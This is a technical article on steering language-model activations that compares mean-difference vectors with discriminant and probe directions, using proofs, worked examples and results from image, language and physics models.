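The largest possible angle depends on how elongated the cloud is. The condition number κ is the variance along the longest axis divided by the variance along the shortest. It is 4.25/0.25 = 17 in the example. For any Δ,

cos(w, Δ) ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ).

The proof takes a few lines. Let A = Σ⁻¹, with eigenvalues between m and M, and scale Δ to a unit vector x. Every eigenvalue a satisfies (M − a)(a − m) ≥ 0, or a² + Mm ≤ (M + m)a. Taking the weighted average of this inequality over the eigenvectors that make up x gives

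‖Ax‖² + Mm ≤ (M + m)·xᵀAx.

The left side is at least 2√(Mm)·‖Ax‖, because a² + b² ≥ 2ab for any real a and b. Dividing by (M + m)‖Ax‖ shows that xᵀAx/‖Ax‖, the cosine between Δ and w, is at least 2√(Mm)/(M + m). This bound equals 2√κ/(1 + κ), since κ = M/m.

This minimum is the matrix's first antieigenvalue, which Gustafson (2015), in *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications*, defines as the cosine of the largest angle through which the matrix can turn a vector. The bound is also a form of Kantorovich's inequality. *A Note on Kantorovich and Ando Inequalities* (2019) gives a version whose constant is the reciprocal of the bound, (M + m)/(2√(Mm)).

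Pham and colleagues prove a weaker bound, cos(w, Δ) ≥ 1/κ. For κ = 17, their bound guarantees a cosine of only 0.06 (an angle of at most 87 degrees), while the sharper bound guarantees 0.46 (at most 63 degrees). Pham and colleagues also write that the two directions are strongly aligned whenever the condition number is bounded, but neither bound supports this unless κ is small. Even with the sharper bound, κ must be below about 2.5 to guarantee a cosine of 0.9, and at κ = 100 the angle can reach 79 degrees.

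With the example's covariance, the angle between w and Δ reaches its maximum of 63 degrees only if the truth direction has a cosine of 0.97 with formality. At the actual cosine of 0.6, the angle is 34 degrees. Features in a large model presumably overlap much less, but there are many more of them. Suppose that unrelated features give 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions a much higher variance than the rest, and that the truth direction is random. About a quarter of Δ's squared length then lies in those 1,024 dimensions. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ almost removes that part, which leaves w about 30 degrees from Δ. So w and Δ can differ noticeably even when no single feature overlaps much with the target.

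Researchers often add a constant γ to every variance before inverting Σ, because Σ is difficult to estimate in so many dimensions. This makes the cloud rounder and moves w towards Δ. In the example, γ = 1 lowers the condition number from 17 to 4.2 and the angle between w and Δ from 34 to 27 degrees. The angle approaches zero as γ grows, so a heavily regularised discriminant direction is close to the mean difference.

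### Pattern and filter

Brain researchers met the same problem earlier, when they trained linear models to decode mental states from recordings and then mapped the weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between finding where a brain function originates, which a surgeon needs to know when deciding where to remove tissue, and decoding signals accurately, which is all a brain-controlled device needs. The weights that decode best form a filter, while the pattern describes how the recorded signals change with the mental state.

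A small example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging paper, shows why a filter and a pattern differ. One measurement equals the quantity of interest minus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Adding them recovers the quantity, so the best decoder is the filter (1, 1). The weights are equal even though the second measurement is pure noise, so they don't show how strongly each measurement is related to the quantity. The pattern is (1, 0) because only the first measurement contains the quantity. Garg and colleagues' probe for "cat", which pointed 45 degrees away from the "cat" vector, is also a filter.

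For a concept with two classes, the pattern is the mean difference, Δ. It comes from regressions that predict each coordinate of the activation from the label, which is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. Each slope is the difference between the two class means in that coordinate. The filter comes from predicting the label from all coordinates at once, which gives the direction of w. Fel and colleagues use this distinction to argue that researchers should specify a concept by its mean difference. Their argument assumes that the concept varies independently of every other feature in the texts used for the estimate. If it does not, Δ also contains the confounds.

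Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies to discriminant weights from a speech decoder. For a single concept, the formula multiplies the weights by the total covariance and divides by the variance of the decoder's output. Applying the formula to w gives a multiple of Δ, but it is less reliable for a regularised probe. In the truth example, weights computed with γ = 1 convert to (2, 0.59) up to scale, which is 16 degrees from Δ, tilted towards formality. Subtracting the class means avoids this error and takes less work.

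The distinction also matters for deleting a concept. Fel and colleagues prove that removing one direction prevents every linear probe from detecting the concept only if that direction is the pattern. In the example, projecting out Δ leaves both classes with the same mean, but projecting out w leaves a class gap of 1.13 along the remaining direction, where a new probe would still be right 61% of the time. The original probe would perform at chance after w is removed, so a researcher who tested only that probe would wrongly conclude that the deletion had worked.

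In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) compared patterns and filters in image classifiers, using concepts they could insert into the images. They added timestamps to skin-lesion photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and changed the parts of computer-generated birds. For each image, the difference between the activations with and without the concept gave a reference direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher cosine similarity with the reference than the filter did. The filter, here the weights of a support vector machine, was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The test favours the pattern because the reference is itself a difference of activations, but it does confirm that the two directions differ enough to matter in real networks.

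Pahde and colleagues also prove that patterns and filters respond in opposite ways to a change of units. Multiplying one coordinate of every activation by 10 multiplies that entry of Δ by 10, but it divides the corresponding weight of an unregularised logistic probe by 10, so that the product of the weight and the coordinate stays the same. A filter is derived to compute a number from an activation, and its derivation gives no reason to think that adding it to an activation makes sense.

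Fel and colleagues point out that each latent in a sparse autoencoder has both kinds of vector, with the encoder weights acting as a filter and the decoder direction as a pattern. This is a reason to steer with decoder directions.

### The cheapest way to raise the log-odds

We can also treat steering as an optimisation problem. Suppose we want to add a vector δ that raises the log-odds of the concept by a fixed amount r. The log-odds are linear in the activation with weights w, so δ must satisfy wᵀδ = r. Many vectors satisfy this equation, and which one makes the smallest change depends on how we measure size.

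If small means short, we minimise the squared Euclidean length δᵀδ. Any part of δ perpendicular to w would add length without changing the log-odds, so the best vector points along w:

δ = (r/‖w‖²)w.

The alternative is to measure a change against the normal variation of activations. The Mahalanobis cost δᵀΣ⁻¹δ charges little for movement in directions in which activations already vary widely, and a lot for movement in directions in which they hardly vary. For a Gaussian class, moving from the mean by δ lowers the log-density by half this cost. To minimise it subject to wᵀδ = r, we introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ, and setting the derivative to zero gives Σ⁻¹δ = λw. Multiplying by Σ yields δ = λΣw = λΔ, and the requirement fixes λ:

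δ = (r/ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ)Δ.

Thus the mean difference is the least unusual shift that achieves a given rise in the log-odds, and the discriminant direction is the shortest.

Whitening shows why the two answers differ. Multiplying each activation by S⁻¹ whitens the activations, making the within-class covariance the identity matrix. In these coordinates, squared Mahalanobis distance is ordinary squared length, and S⁻¹Δ is both the mean difference and the discriminant direction. Converting S⁻¹Δ back to the original coordinates gives different results for a shift and for probe weights. Multiplying a shift by S undoes the whitening and gives SS⁻¹Δ = Δ. Probe weights must instead give the original activation the same score as the whitened one. Since (S⁻¹Δ)ᵀ(S⁻¹h) = (Σ⁻¹Δ)ᵀh, those weights are w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

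In the worked example, moving from the mean of the false statements to the mean of the true ones raises the log-odds by 10.58. Two shifts that achieve this rise compare as follows:

| Shift | Vector | Length | Mahalanobis cost | Change in truth | Change in formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along Δ | (2.00, 0.00) | 2.00 | 10.58 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| Along w | (1.36, −0.93) | 1.65 | 10.89 | +2.06 | −1.16 |

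The shift along w is 17% shorter, but its Mahalanobis cost is 3% higher. The difference in cost is small because formality varies widely, so the 1.16 drop that this shift causes is not unusual. Mahalanobis cost measures how atypical the steered activation is, not how many features have changed. The stronger reason to prefer Δ in this example is that it does not change formality.

Euclidean length also has some merit as a measure of a steering vector's size, although it depends on the choice of units. Each layer rescales its input, so a longer steering vector shrinks the activation's other content more. If later layers also detect truth with weights close to w, a vector along w has the largest effect on them for its length. A vector of the same length along Δ has cos(w, Δ) times that effect, or 83% of it in the example.

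Both calculations use the log-odds of an ideal outside observer who knows Σ and both means. A language model's later layers may combine the coordinates differently, and its behaviour may not follow those log-odds. The optimisation can rank shifts by efficiency only if a change in the log-odds is a good proxy for the change in behaviour that the researcher wants.

### From the discriminant direction to the principal component

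Fel and colleagues place w and Δ in a larger family of directions, using a method called continuum regression that Stone and Brooks introduced in 1990. For a direction v of length 1, let V be the total variance of the activations along v, and let R² be the squared correlation between vᵀh and the class label. The method looks for the direction that maximises

R²V^γ,

where the exponent γ sets the weight of variance relative to correlation. (This γ has nothing to do with the constant that regularises Σ.)

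At γ = 0, the solution depends only on correlation and is the least-squares direction, which is also the direction of w. As γ approaches infinity, variance dominates and the solution approaches the first principal component of the activations. This component does not depend on the labels, unlike the principal component of paired differences in *Representation Engineering*.

The mean difference is the solution at γ = 1. With classes of equal size, R² = (vᵀΔ)²/(4V). Multiplying by V cancels the variance and leaves (vᵀΔ)²/4, which is largest when v points along Δ. For the worked example, the family runs as follows, where a positive angle means a turn towards formality:

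| γ | Angle from Δ | Classification accuracy | Change in formality per unit of truth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least squares) | −34° | 95% | −0.56 |
| 0.5 | −25° | 92% | −0.44 |
| 1 (mean difference) | 0° | 78% | 0 |
| 2 | 21° | 70% | +0.65 |
| ∞ (principal component) | 46° | 63% | +5.7 |

The variance in formality tilts the direction away from formality when γ < 1 and towards it when γ > 1, so steering removes formality in the first case and adds it in the second. Steering leaves formality unchanged only at γ = 1, where Σ does not affect the direction. The principal component is a poor steering vector here because it adds nearly six units of formality for every unit of truth.

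Because of the cancellation at γ = 1, Δ is the direction to use for changing one feature and no other, but γ = 1 isn't necessarily best for other purposes. Fel and colleagues tested the whole range of γ when they trained an image classifier to distinguish land birds from water birds without relying on the background. They estimated a background direction for each γ and penalised the classifier for using it. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background was lowest at γ = 0 (61% to 63%) and reached a plateau between γ = 1 and γ = 2. For a nonlinear classifier, γ = 1.5 was about 1.5 points better than the mean difference. Their explanation is that the least-squares direction has little variance, so a classifier penalised along it can still use the high-variance coordinates, which contain most of the background information.

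## Do mean differences steer better than discriminant and probe directions?

In most published comparisons, the mean difference Δ steers better than a probe's weights, often by a wide margin. But these comparisons rarely match the strengths of the vectors, and few include the discriminant direction w itself. The main result in favour of w comes from a 2026 method for improving mathematical reasoning, which uses w both to decide when to steer and as the steering direction.

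### Making a model treat false statements as true

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested whether directions that separate true statements from false ones also change how a model treats a statement. They computed each direction from one kind of statement, such as claims about which country a city is in, and used it to steer the model on claims about what a Spanish word means. The prompt gave two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new statement for the model to label.

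To find where to steer, they ran LLaMA-2-13B on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and copied its activations, one at a time, into a run where "Chicago" replaced "Toronto". Copying affected the model's answer at the city's name, at the end of the statement (its last word and full stop) and at the position where the model answers. They steered at the end of the statement because the activations there can reflect the whole claim.

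Their score is the normalized indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over statements. Write D₊ for true statements, D₋ for false ones, and D₋* for false ones after adding the vector. Then

NIE (false→true) = (D₋* − D₋) / (D₊ − D₋).

If D₋ is −0.5, D₊ is 0.7 and steering raises the false statements to 0.4, the NIE is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. A value of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. For the reverse test, the researchers subtract the vector from true statements. The results were:

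| Statements used to find the direction | Direction | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
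| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

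On the 13B model, the mean difference from city statements closed 77% of the gap between false and true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic probe. On the 70B model the two were nearly equal. Across the four sets of true and false statements, the mean difference had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. It also beat contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding a direction that puts opposite claims far apart.

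Classification accuracy did not predict these differences. With every method, probes trained on the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, yet on the 13B model the logistic direction had NIEs of only 0.07 and 0.13. Adding the "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on the translations but cut the mean difference's NIE from 0.71 to 0.26. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

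Part of the logistic probe's deficit may come from its length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that, by the probe's own score, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. If the probe has weights b, the vector θ must satisfy bᵀθ = bᵀΔ. The mean difference meets this condition at its full length. A vector along b meets it at the length

‖Δ‖ cos(b, Δ),

and its component along Δ is shorter still, ‖Δ‖ cos²(b, Δ). With a cosine of 0.4, the logistic vector is 40% as long as Δ and moves the activation only 16% as far along Δ. If the model responded only to movement along Δ, and in proportion to it, that would turn an NIE of 0.77 into 0.12, close to the 0.13 in the table. At the same length as Δ, the logistic vector would then score about 0.31. So the direction could still be worse, but by much less than the table suggests.

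A high NIE shows that a vector changes the model's answer, but the vector need not represent truth. The vectors in the last two rows of the table come from nonfactual text that ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one. Probes trained on this text do worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the mean difference vector from it had an NIE of 0.70 on the 13B model, almost as high as the vector from city statements. A likely explanation is that the model also assigns much higher probability to true translations than to false ones, with a correlation of 0.95.

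### Seven behaviours and four kinds of vector

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, ran a broader comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat across seven behaviours, including corrigibility, refusal and wealth-seeking. They steered the residual stream at layer 13 with each of four vectors: the mean difference, the first principal component of the pair differences, the first principal component of the activations, and the weights of a linear classifier. For multiple-choice questions, they used separate validation questions to pick the best multiplier for each vector from six values between 0.5 and 3.

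They also turned the questions into open-ended ones and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 10 how well each answer showed the behaviour. The score is the rating with the vector added minus the rating with it subtracted, both at a multiplier of 1. The table gives averages over the seven behaviours. The last column covers only questions where the unsteered model already preferred the matching answer.

| Vector | Probability of the matching answer, steering towards it | Same, steering away from it | Difference in GPT-4 rating | Change on questions already answered as intended |
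|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71.1% | 22.6% | 1.09 | −27.4 points |
| Classifier weights | 56.2% | 33.1% | 1.65 | +7.6 points |
| Principal component of pair differences | 53.0% | 41.5% | −0.05 | −5.5 points |
| Principal component of activations | 53.0% | 44.8% | 0.24 | −6.3 points |

On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference steered best for all seven behaviours in both directions. Plots of the corrigibility activations help explain why the principal components did badly. The two classes separated along the mean difference and the classifier weights, but the first principal component of the pair differences was nearly at right angles to the line between the classes.

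The open-ended results are less clear. The mean difference won on four behaviours and the classifier on three, but the classifier's wins were larger. On corrigibility, the classifier changed the rating by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference, and this result alone gives the classifier the higher average. Im and Li conclude that the mean difference works best on most behaviours, which is true if we count wins.

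The vectors also had different lengths, so the same multiplier changed the activations by different amounts. Im and Li gave the principal components a length of 1 and the classifier vector a length equal to the standard deviation of the activations along it. The mean difference kept its natural length. In their plots, the classifier vector points in a similar direction to the mean difference but is much shorter, and they attribute its weaker multiple-choice results to its length. If the best multiplier for a short vector was above 3, the search could not have found it. The experiment compares standard methods, including their scaling rules, so it is weaker evidence about the directions themselves.

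The last column shows a drawback of the mean difference's larger effect. For every behaviour, adding the mean difference made the intended answer less likely on questions that the model already answered as intended, while adding the classifier vector made it more likely. Im and Li explain that the mean difference moves negative examples to where the positive ones are, so it can push an already positive example too far.

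Some of these losses are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. For corrigibility, the average loss was 44 points on questions where the unsteered model preferred the corrigible answer, yet the average over all questions after steering was 85.7%. Even if every other question reached 100%, both figures can hold only if those questions made up at most 32% of the total. Otherwise the two tests must have used different steering strengths.

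### Evidence from image classifiers

Experiments on images can check a direction more strictly, because researchers can insert a concept into a picture and know what changed. Pahde and colleagues found that their patterns were closer than filters to the true change in activations. They also tested the effects of using each kind of direction.

One of their tests uses the same gradient calculation as attribution patching to estimate how sensitive a class score is to steering along a concept direction. In a two-dimensional example, the class score had weights (1, −1) and the concept moved activations along (1, 1), so the concept could not affect the score. The pattern correctly gave a sensitivity of zero. The filter gave a sensitivity that depended on the angle of an unrelated source of noise, so adding the filter would have changed the score even though the concept has no effect on it.

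They repeated the test on networks trained to recognise ten classes of computer-generated birds. A single part, such as the wings or the beak, defined each class, and all other parts were random, so the network had to use the defining part. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern gave sensitivities of the same sign for every image with the defining part, as expected, while the filters gave mixed signs. In ResNet18, both kinds of direction gave consistent signs.

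Pahde and colleagues then used the directions to remove shortcuts. They trained classifiers on skin photographs in which some melanoma images carried a timestamp, and fine-tuned them with a penalty on the squared sensitivity to the timestamp direction. In VGG16, the share of the network's evidence coming from the timestamp area fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to 54–60% with the four filters.

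Other networks gave mixed results. When every test image carried a timestamp, ResNet18's accuracy rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern and to 60% with the best filter, but the pattern also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. On the brightened hand X-rays, ResNet18 reached 74% with a logistic filter and 67% with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suggest that useful signals may have correlated with the brightness direction, so penalising the pattern would have removed them too.

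Fel and colleagues used a similar penalty in their Waterbirds experiments. They trained on 2,066 birds, with every land bird on a land background and every water bird on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. They estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. When they applied the penalty to the mean difference at the last layer of a fully trainable network, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

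Their sweep along the continuum-regression family also concerns training penalties on a vision model and involved no steering. Accuracy was worst at Fisher's end and levelled off around the mean difference. A change of background moves the activation along Δ, so a linear classifier ignores the background only if its weights are at right angles to Δ. The result is therefore good evidence that Δ is the direction in which activations move when the background changes, but the sweep did not test whether adding Δ to a language model's activations changes its text more cleanly.

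### A method that steers along w

The strongest case for the discriminant direction comes from *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present DynaSteer, a method for steering a model's reasoning towards a correct answer. They look for "forks", sentences at which the model is very uncertain about its next tokens, and let the model finish the solution ten times from each fork. If all ten answers are correct, the activation at the fork goes into the positive class, and if all ten are wrong, it goes into the negative class. They discard forks with mixed results.

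DynaSteer works with the outputs of selected attention heads. It groups the differences between positive and negative activations into clusters, which are meant to correspond to kinds of reasoning, and computes a steering vector w = Σ⁻¹Δ within each cluster. When the model writes a sentence with high uncertainty early in a solution, DynaSteer deletes the sentence, adds the vectors and has the model write it again.

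DynaSteer was more accurate than three earlier steering methods and a prompt that tells the model to wait and think again, on all five benchmarks and all three models tested. The first three columns below are mathematics benchmarks and the last two are coding benchmarks. Each variant changes one component of DynaSteer and was tested on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Variant | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
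|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.6 | 69.2 | 40.0 | 65.2 | 50.3 |
| Best earlier steering method | 81.7 | 72.8 | 42.5 | 65.9 | 51.3 |
| DynaSteer, with w | 82.9 | 74.8 | 47.5 | 67.7 | 54.5 |
| Mean difference in place of w | 81.5 | 72.6 | 42.5 | 65.9 | 52.9 |
| Direction of greatest variance in place of w | 81.9 | 73.2 | 42.5 | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| With w, but no clusters | 81.7 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 66.5 | 53.2 |
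| Single tokens in place of whole sentences | 81.3 | 71.8 | 37.5 | 64.6 | 48.9 |

DynaSteer raises accuracy by 4.6 points on average. Replacing w with the mean difference removes 2.4 of those points and leaves the method roughly level with the best earlier ones on four of the five benchmarks. Some of the drops come from few problems, since the 5 points lost on AMC23 are two problems out of 40 and the 2.2 points lost on MATH500 are 11 out of 500, but w did better than the mean difference on all five benchmarks. Dropping the clusters removes 1.6 points, and working with single tokens removes the whole gain.

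The swap changes more than the direction, because DynaSteer also uses w to decide how strongly to steer. For each activation it computes

strength = α·tanh(max(0, (m − wᵀh)/s)),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of wᵀh among the positive examples. An activation that already scores above the positive average gets no push, and one far below it gets a push of nearly α. This gate has to tell good reasoning from bad, which is the task for which w is optimal. In fact, the argument that Wang and colleagues give for w is mostly about the gate. When they scored activations along the mean difference, reasoning that was already on course received 39% as strong a push as reasoning that had gone wrong. Scoring along w reduced this overlap.

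So the gain may come from steering the right sentences, from moving the activations in a better direction, or from both. The vectors in DynaSteer also keep the length of Σ⁻¹Δ, so replacing them with Δ changes the steering strength unless the researcher retunes α. The direction of greatest variance, which ignores the labels, did at least as well as the mean difference on every benchmark. We would expect the labels to help if the swap measured only how well a direction represents correct reasoning.

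A variant that computes the strength with w and adds Δ would separate the two explanations, but the DynaSteer ablations do not include one. They therefore support w more firmly as a detector than as a steering vector. Fel and colleagues point out that LEACE, a method for deleting a concept from activations, already uses separate directions for these two steps, measuring the amount of the concept with the filter and subtracting that amount along the pattern.

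### A comparison at equal effect

A cleaner way to compare directions is to scale each vector to produce the same intended change, then measure what else changes. This is difficult with text because both measurements depend on a grader. In *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a small network that generates particle collisions, where both changes can be measured exactly using physics. In real data, the mass spectrum of muon pairs has several peaks, including one from the Z boson at about 91 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass). The researchers tried to move this peak without changing the rest of the spectrum.

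They chose strengths that moved the peak equally far with each vector, then measured the average relative change in the number of muon pairs in each mass range below 60 GeV. This side effect was twice as large for Fisher's direction (0.72) as for the mean difference (0.36). It was only 0.11 for a third direction, which maximised the average squared response of pairs near the Z peak relative to the squared response of all pairs.

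Urquía-Calderón and colleagues computed this Δ and w from gradients, which measure how each pair's mass would respond to a change in the activations, whereas the usual Δ and w come from the activations themselves. They had first tried a mean difference and a probe computed from activations, but both changed the spectrum in ways that made no physical sense. The result is therefore weak evidence about language models, where the mean difference of activations is already a strong baseline on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. But a language-model study could use the same design, matching vectors on how strongly the concept appears and then comparing relevance, fluency and unrelated behaviours.

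### Estimating the covariance matrix

A fair test of w also requires estimating Σ, which is much harder than estimating Δ. With n texts in two classes, the sample covariance matrix has a rank of at most n − 2. For 500 texts and activations of 4,096 numbers, the sample therefore has zero variance in at least 3,598 dimensions. The formula for w divides by these variances, so the inverse of the sample covariance matrix does not exist.

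With more texts than dimensions, the matrix is invertible, but its inverse can still be inaccurate. Suppose the true cloud has variance 1 in every direction, so that w and Δ point the same way, and there are twice as many texts as dimensions. Random matrix theory predicts that the variances along the estimated cloud's axes will range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The estimated cloud is therefore elongated, with a condition number of about 34, although the true value is 1.

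Inverting this matrix stretches the directions in which the variance happened to come out too small. For Gaussian data with d dimensions and n texts, where n is well above d, the cosine between the estimated w and the true one is about

√(1 − d/n).

At n = 2d this is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, even if the estimate of Δ is perfect. When the true cloud is not round, the same factor multiplies d′. In the example with truth and formality, d′ along w would fall from 3.25 to 2.30, and classification accuracy from 95% to 87%. Reaching a factor of 0.95 takes about ten times as many texts as dimensions, or 41,000 texts for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Braun's mean differences needed only a few hundred texts.

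The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the sample covariance with the identity matrix I:

Σ̂ = (1 − ζ)Σ + ζI, with ζ between 0 and 1.

Wang and colleagues do this in DynaSteer and set ζ with the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which aims to minimize the expected squared error in its estimate of Σ. That is a sensible way to estimate Σ, but it may not give the best steering vector. Shrinkage moves w towards Δ, as adding a constant to every variance does, and at ζ = 1 the formula returns Δ exactly. Two studies that use a "discriminant" vector may therefore be testing quite different directions.

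The effect of ζ also depends on the units. If a typical variance is 0.01, then at ζ = 0.1 the identity matrix contributes 0.1 to each variance and the data contribute 0.009, so the resulting direction is almost that of Δ. Scaling the identity matrix to the average variance avoids this problem.

A simpler remedy is to ignore the covariances, as naive Bayes does. That leaves 4,096 variances to estimate instead of 8.4 million variances and covariances, and each entry of w is the corresponding entry of Δ divided by that coordinate's variance. Bickel and Levina proved in 2004 that such a classifier can greatly outperform Fisher's rule when there are many more variables than observations. In the truth and formality example, however, it gives the same direction as Δ, so it loses all the accuracy that w gained by using the covariances.

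This simpler version might be enough for DynaSteer. Wang and colleagues blame the weakness of the mean difference on a few uninformative coordinates with very large variances, and dividing by each coordinate's variance would reduce their influence. In their experiments, accuracy on MATH500 rose to 74.8% with five clusters but fell to 72.4% with eight, which they attribute to unstable estimates of the full covariance matrix in the smaller clusters. Estimating that matrix was also easier than in most steering studies, because the output of one attention head usually has only about a hundred dimensions. With a few hundred texts and the full residual stream, a researcher can compare Δ only with a heavily regularised w, not with w itself.

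## What can be proved about adding the mean difference?

In most experiments, the mean difference Δ works better than probe weights, but the results don't show why. Several theorems give possible reasons, using different definitions of the best direction. One shows that Δ is the safest direction when nobody knows how the model reads a concept, and others show that Δ is the smallest change that moves one class mean onto another. The proofs are short, so their value depends mostly on whether real models satisfy the assumptions.

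### A guarantee when the model's own concept is unknown

Suppose a researcher labels statements as true or false, but the model uses a slightly different concept, such as "widely believed". Later layers read this concept as a linear score, βᵀh + a, with coefficients β that the researcher doesn't know. Adding a vector v changes the score by βᵀv, so if the researcher knew β, the best v of a given length would point along it. Nora Belrose (2023), of the research group EleutherAI, worked out which direction to choose when β is unknown.

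She assumes that the model's score carries at least some information about the researcher's labels. She makes this precise with a loss function, which penalises wrong predictions. A linear predictor is admissible if its average loss is lower than that of the best constant prediction, which ignores the activation. The loss must be convex, and it must never increase when the score rises on a text with the concept or falls on a text without it. The usual loss for logistic regression meets both conditions.

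Every admissible predictor has βᵀΔ > 0. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

1. If βᵀΔ ≤ 0, texts with the concept have an average score no higher than texts without it.
2. Replace each text's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the average loss (Jensen's inequality).
3. Replace both class averages with the overall average. Texts with the concept now score the same or higher, and texts without it score the same or lower, so again the loss cannot rise.
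4. All texts now have the same score. The original predictor therefore did no better than a constant, so it was not admissible.

The converse also holds, up to scale. Suppose βᵀΔ > 0 and we add cβᵀh to the best constant prediction, for a small positive c. To first order, the loss changes by −kcβᵀΔ for some positive k, so the loss falls and the new predictor is admissible.

The admissible coefficient vectors therefore point in every direction less than 90 degrees from Δ. Any steering direction other than Δ is more than 90 degrees from some of them, so adding it would lower those predictors' scores. In the truth and formality example, Δ is (2, 0) and the discriminant direction w is (5.29, −3.61). A truth predictor with coefficients (1, 2) would classify 59% of statements correctly, so a scaled version of it is admissible. Adding Δ raises its score by 2, but adding w lowers it by 1.93. Belrose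 concludes that Δ is the maximin direction, the one whose worst-case effect is best.

Her proof of this last step has a small gap because it lets the part of β perpendicular to Δ grow without limit, and very large coefficients can make a predictor worse than a constant. The conclusion still holds, because a direction is worse than Δ if even one admissible predictor's score drops in response to it.

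### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size. Mixing an admissible predictor with the best constant predictor gives another admissible predictor with smaller coefficients, which can be made as close to zero as we like. The worst-case effect of Δ is therefore zero, and Δ is the best direction only because every other direction has a negative worst case.

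That worst case may also be unlikely. A direction one degree away from Δ fails only for readouts more than 89 degrees from Δ. A researcher who knows something about how the model reads the concept might reasonably accept that risk for a larger typical effect.

The same geometry applies when the researcher has only an estimate of Δ. An estimate with a cosine of 0.93 to the true Δ, like the one from 500 texts per class in the earlier calculation, is about 22 degrees off. Adding it will raise the score of every readout within 68 degrees of the true Δ, but may not raise the scores of readouts further away.

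We can understand the theorem more directly by reading βᵀΔ as the average score of texts with the concept minus the average score of texts without it. At α = 1, adding Δ shifts every linear score by this difference. If the texts with the concept are also more polite, a linear politeness score rises by the average difference in politeness. So the argument for the intended effect also predicts side effects on every other linearly readable concept that helps predict the labels. It can even predict side effects on concepts that do not differ between the classes, as with the dot product fᵀh in the truth example.

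The guarantee is also limited to the concept that the model uses, which on new texts may differ from the one the researcher labelled. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes such a case in Gemma-3-4B on multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. A vector built to favour correct answers instead favoured whichever answer the unsteered model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

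The training questions mattered in the same way. Reversing which answer was more probable in them nearly reversed the vector's direction, even though wrong answers were still subtracted from correct ones. This suggests that the vector mostly encoded which answer the model already preferred. Such a vector can satisfy Belrose's theorem, because it raises a score that predicted the labels in the training questions, and still make answers worse on other questions.

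### The best constant shift between pairs

Im and Li give a different justification, which does not mention how the model reads a concept. Their Theorem 3.1 concerns contrastive pairs with activations h₊ and h₋. It looks for the vector v that brings each steered negative activation, h₋ + v, as close as possible to its positive partner. The objective is the average squared distance:

L(v) = E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖².

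Since the average of h₊ − h₋ is Δ, this expands to

L(v) = ‖Δ − v‖² + E‖(h₊ − h₋) − Δ‖².

The second term does not depend on v, so v = Δ is the best choice. The theorem assumes that both classes have finite means, and the objective is finite only if the differences also have finite variance. The activations can otherwise have any distribution, and the pairs can be matched or random.

The result is so general because it restates the fact that the mean is the point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points. It does not show that adding Δ changes the model's behaviour. It also assumes that every difference between the paired activations should be copied, including any imbalance in the answer letters.

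Im and Li warn that the vector that is best on average may not be best for each example. Suppose that two pairs differ by 3 and by −1 along some direction. The mean difference is 1, and adding it moves the second negative activation away from its partner. The second term of L(v) measures how much the differences vary across pairs. Researchers can compute this term before steering. If it is large compared with ‖Δ‖², no constant shift will fit most pairs well.

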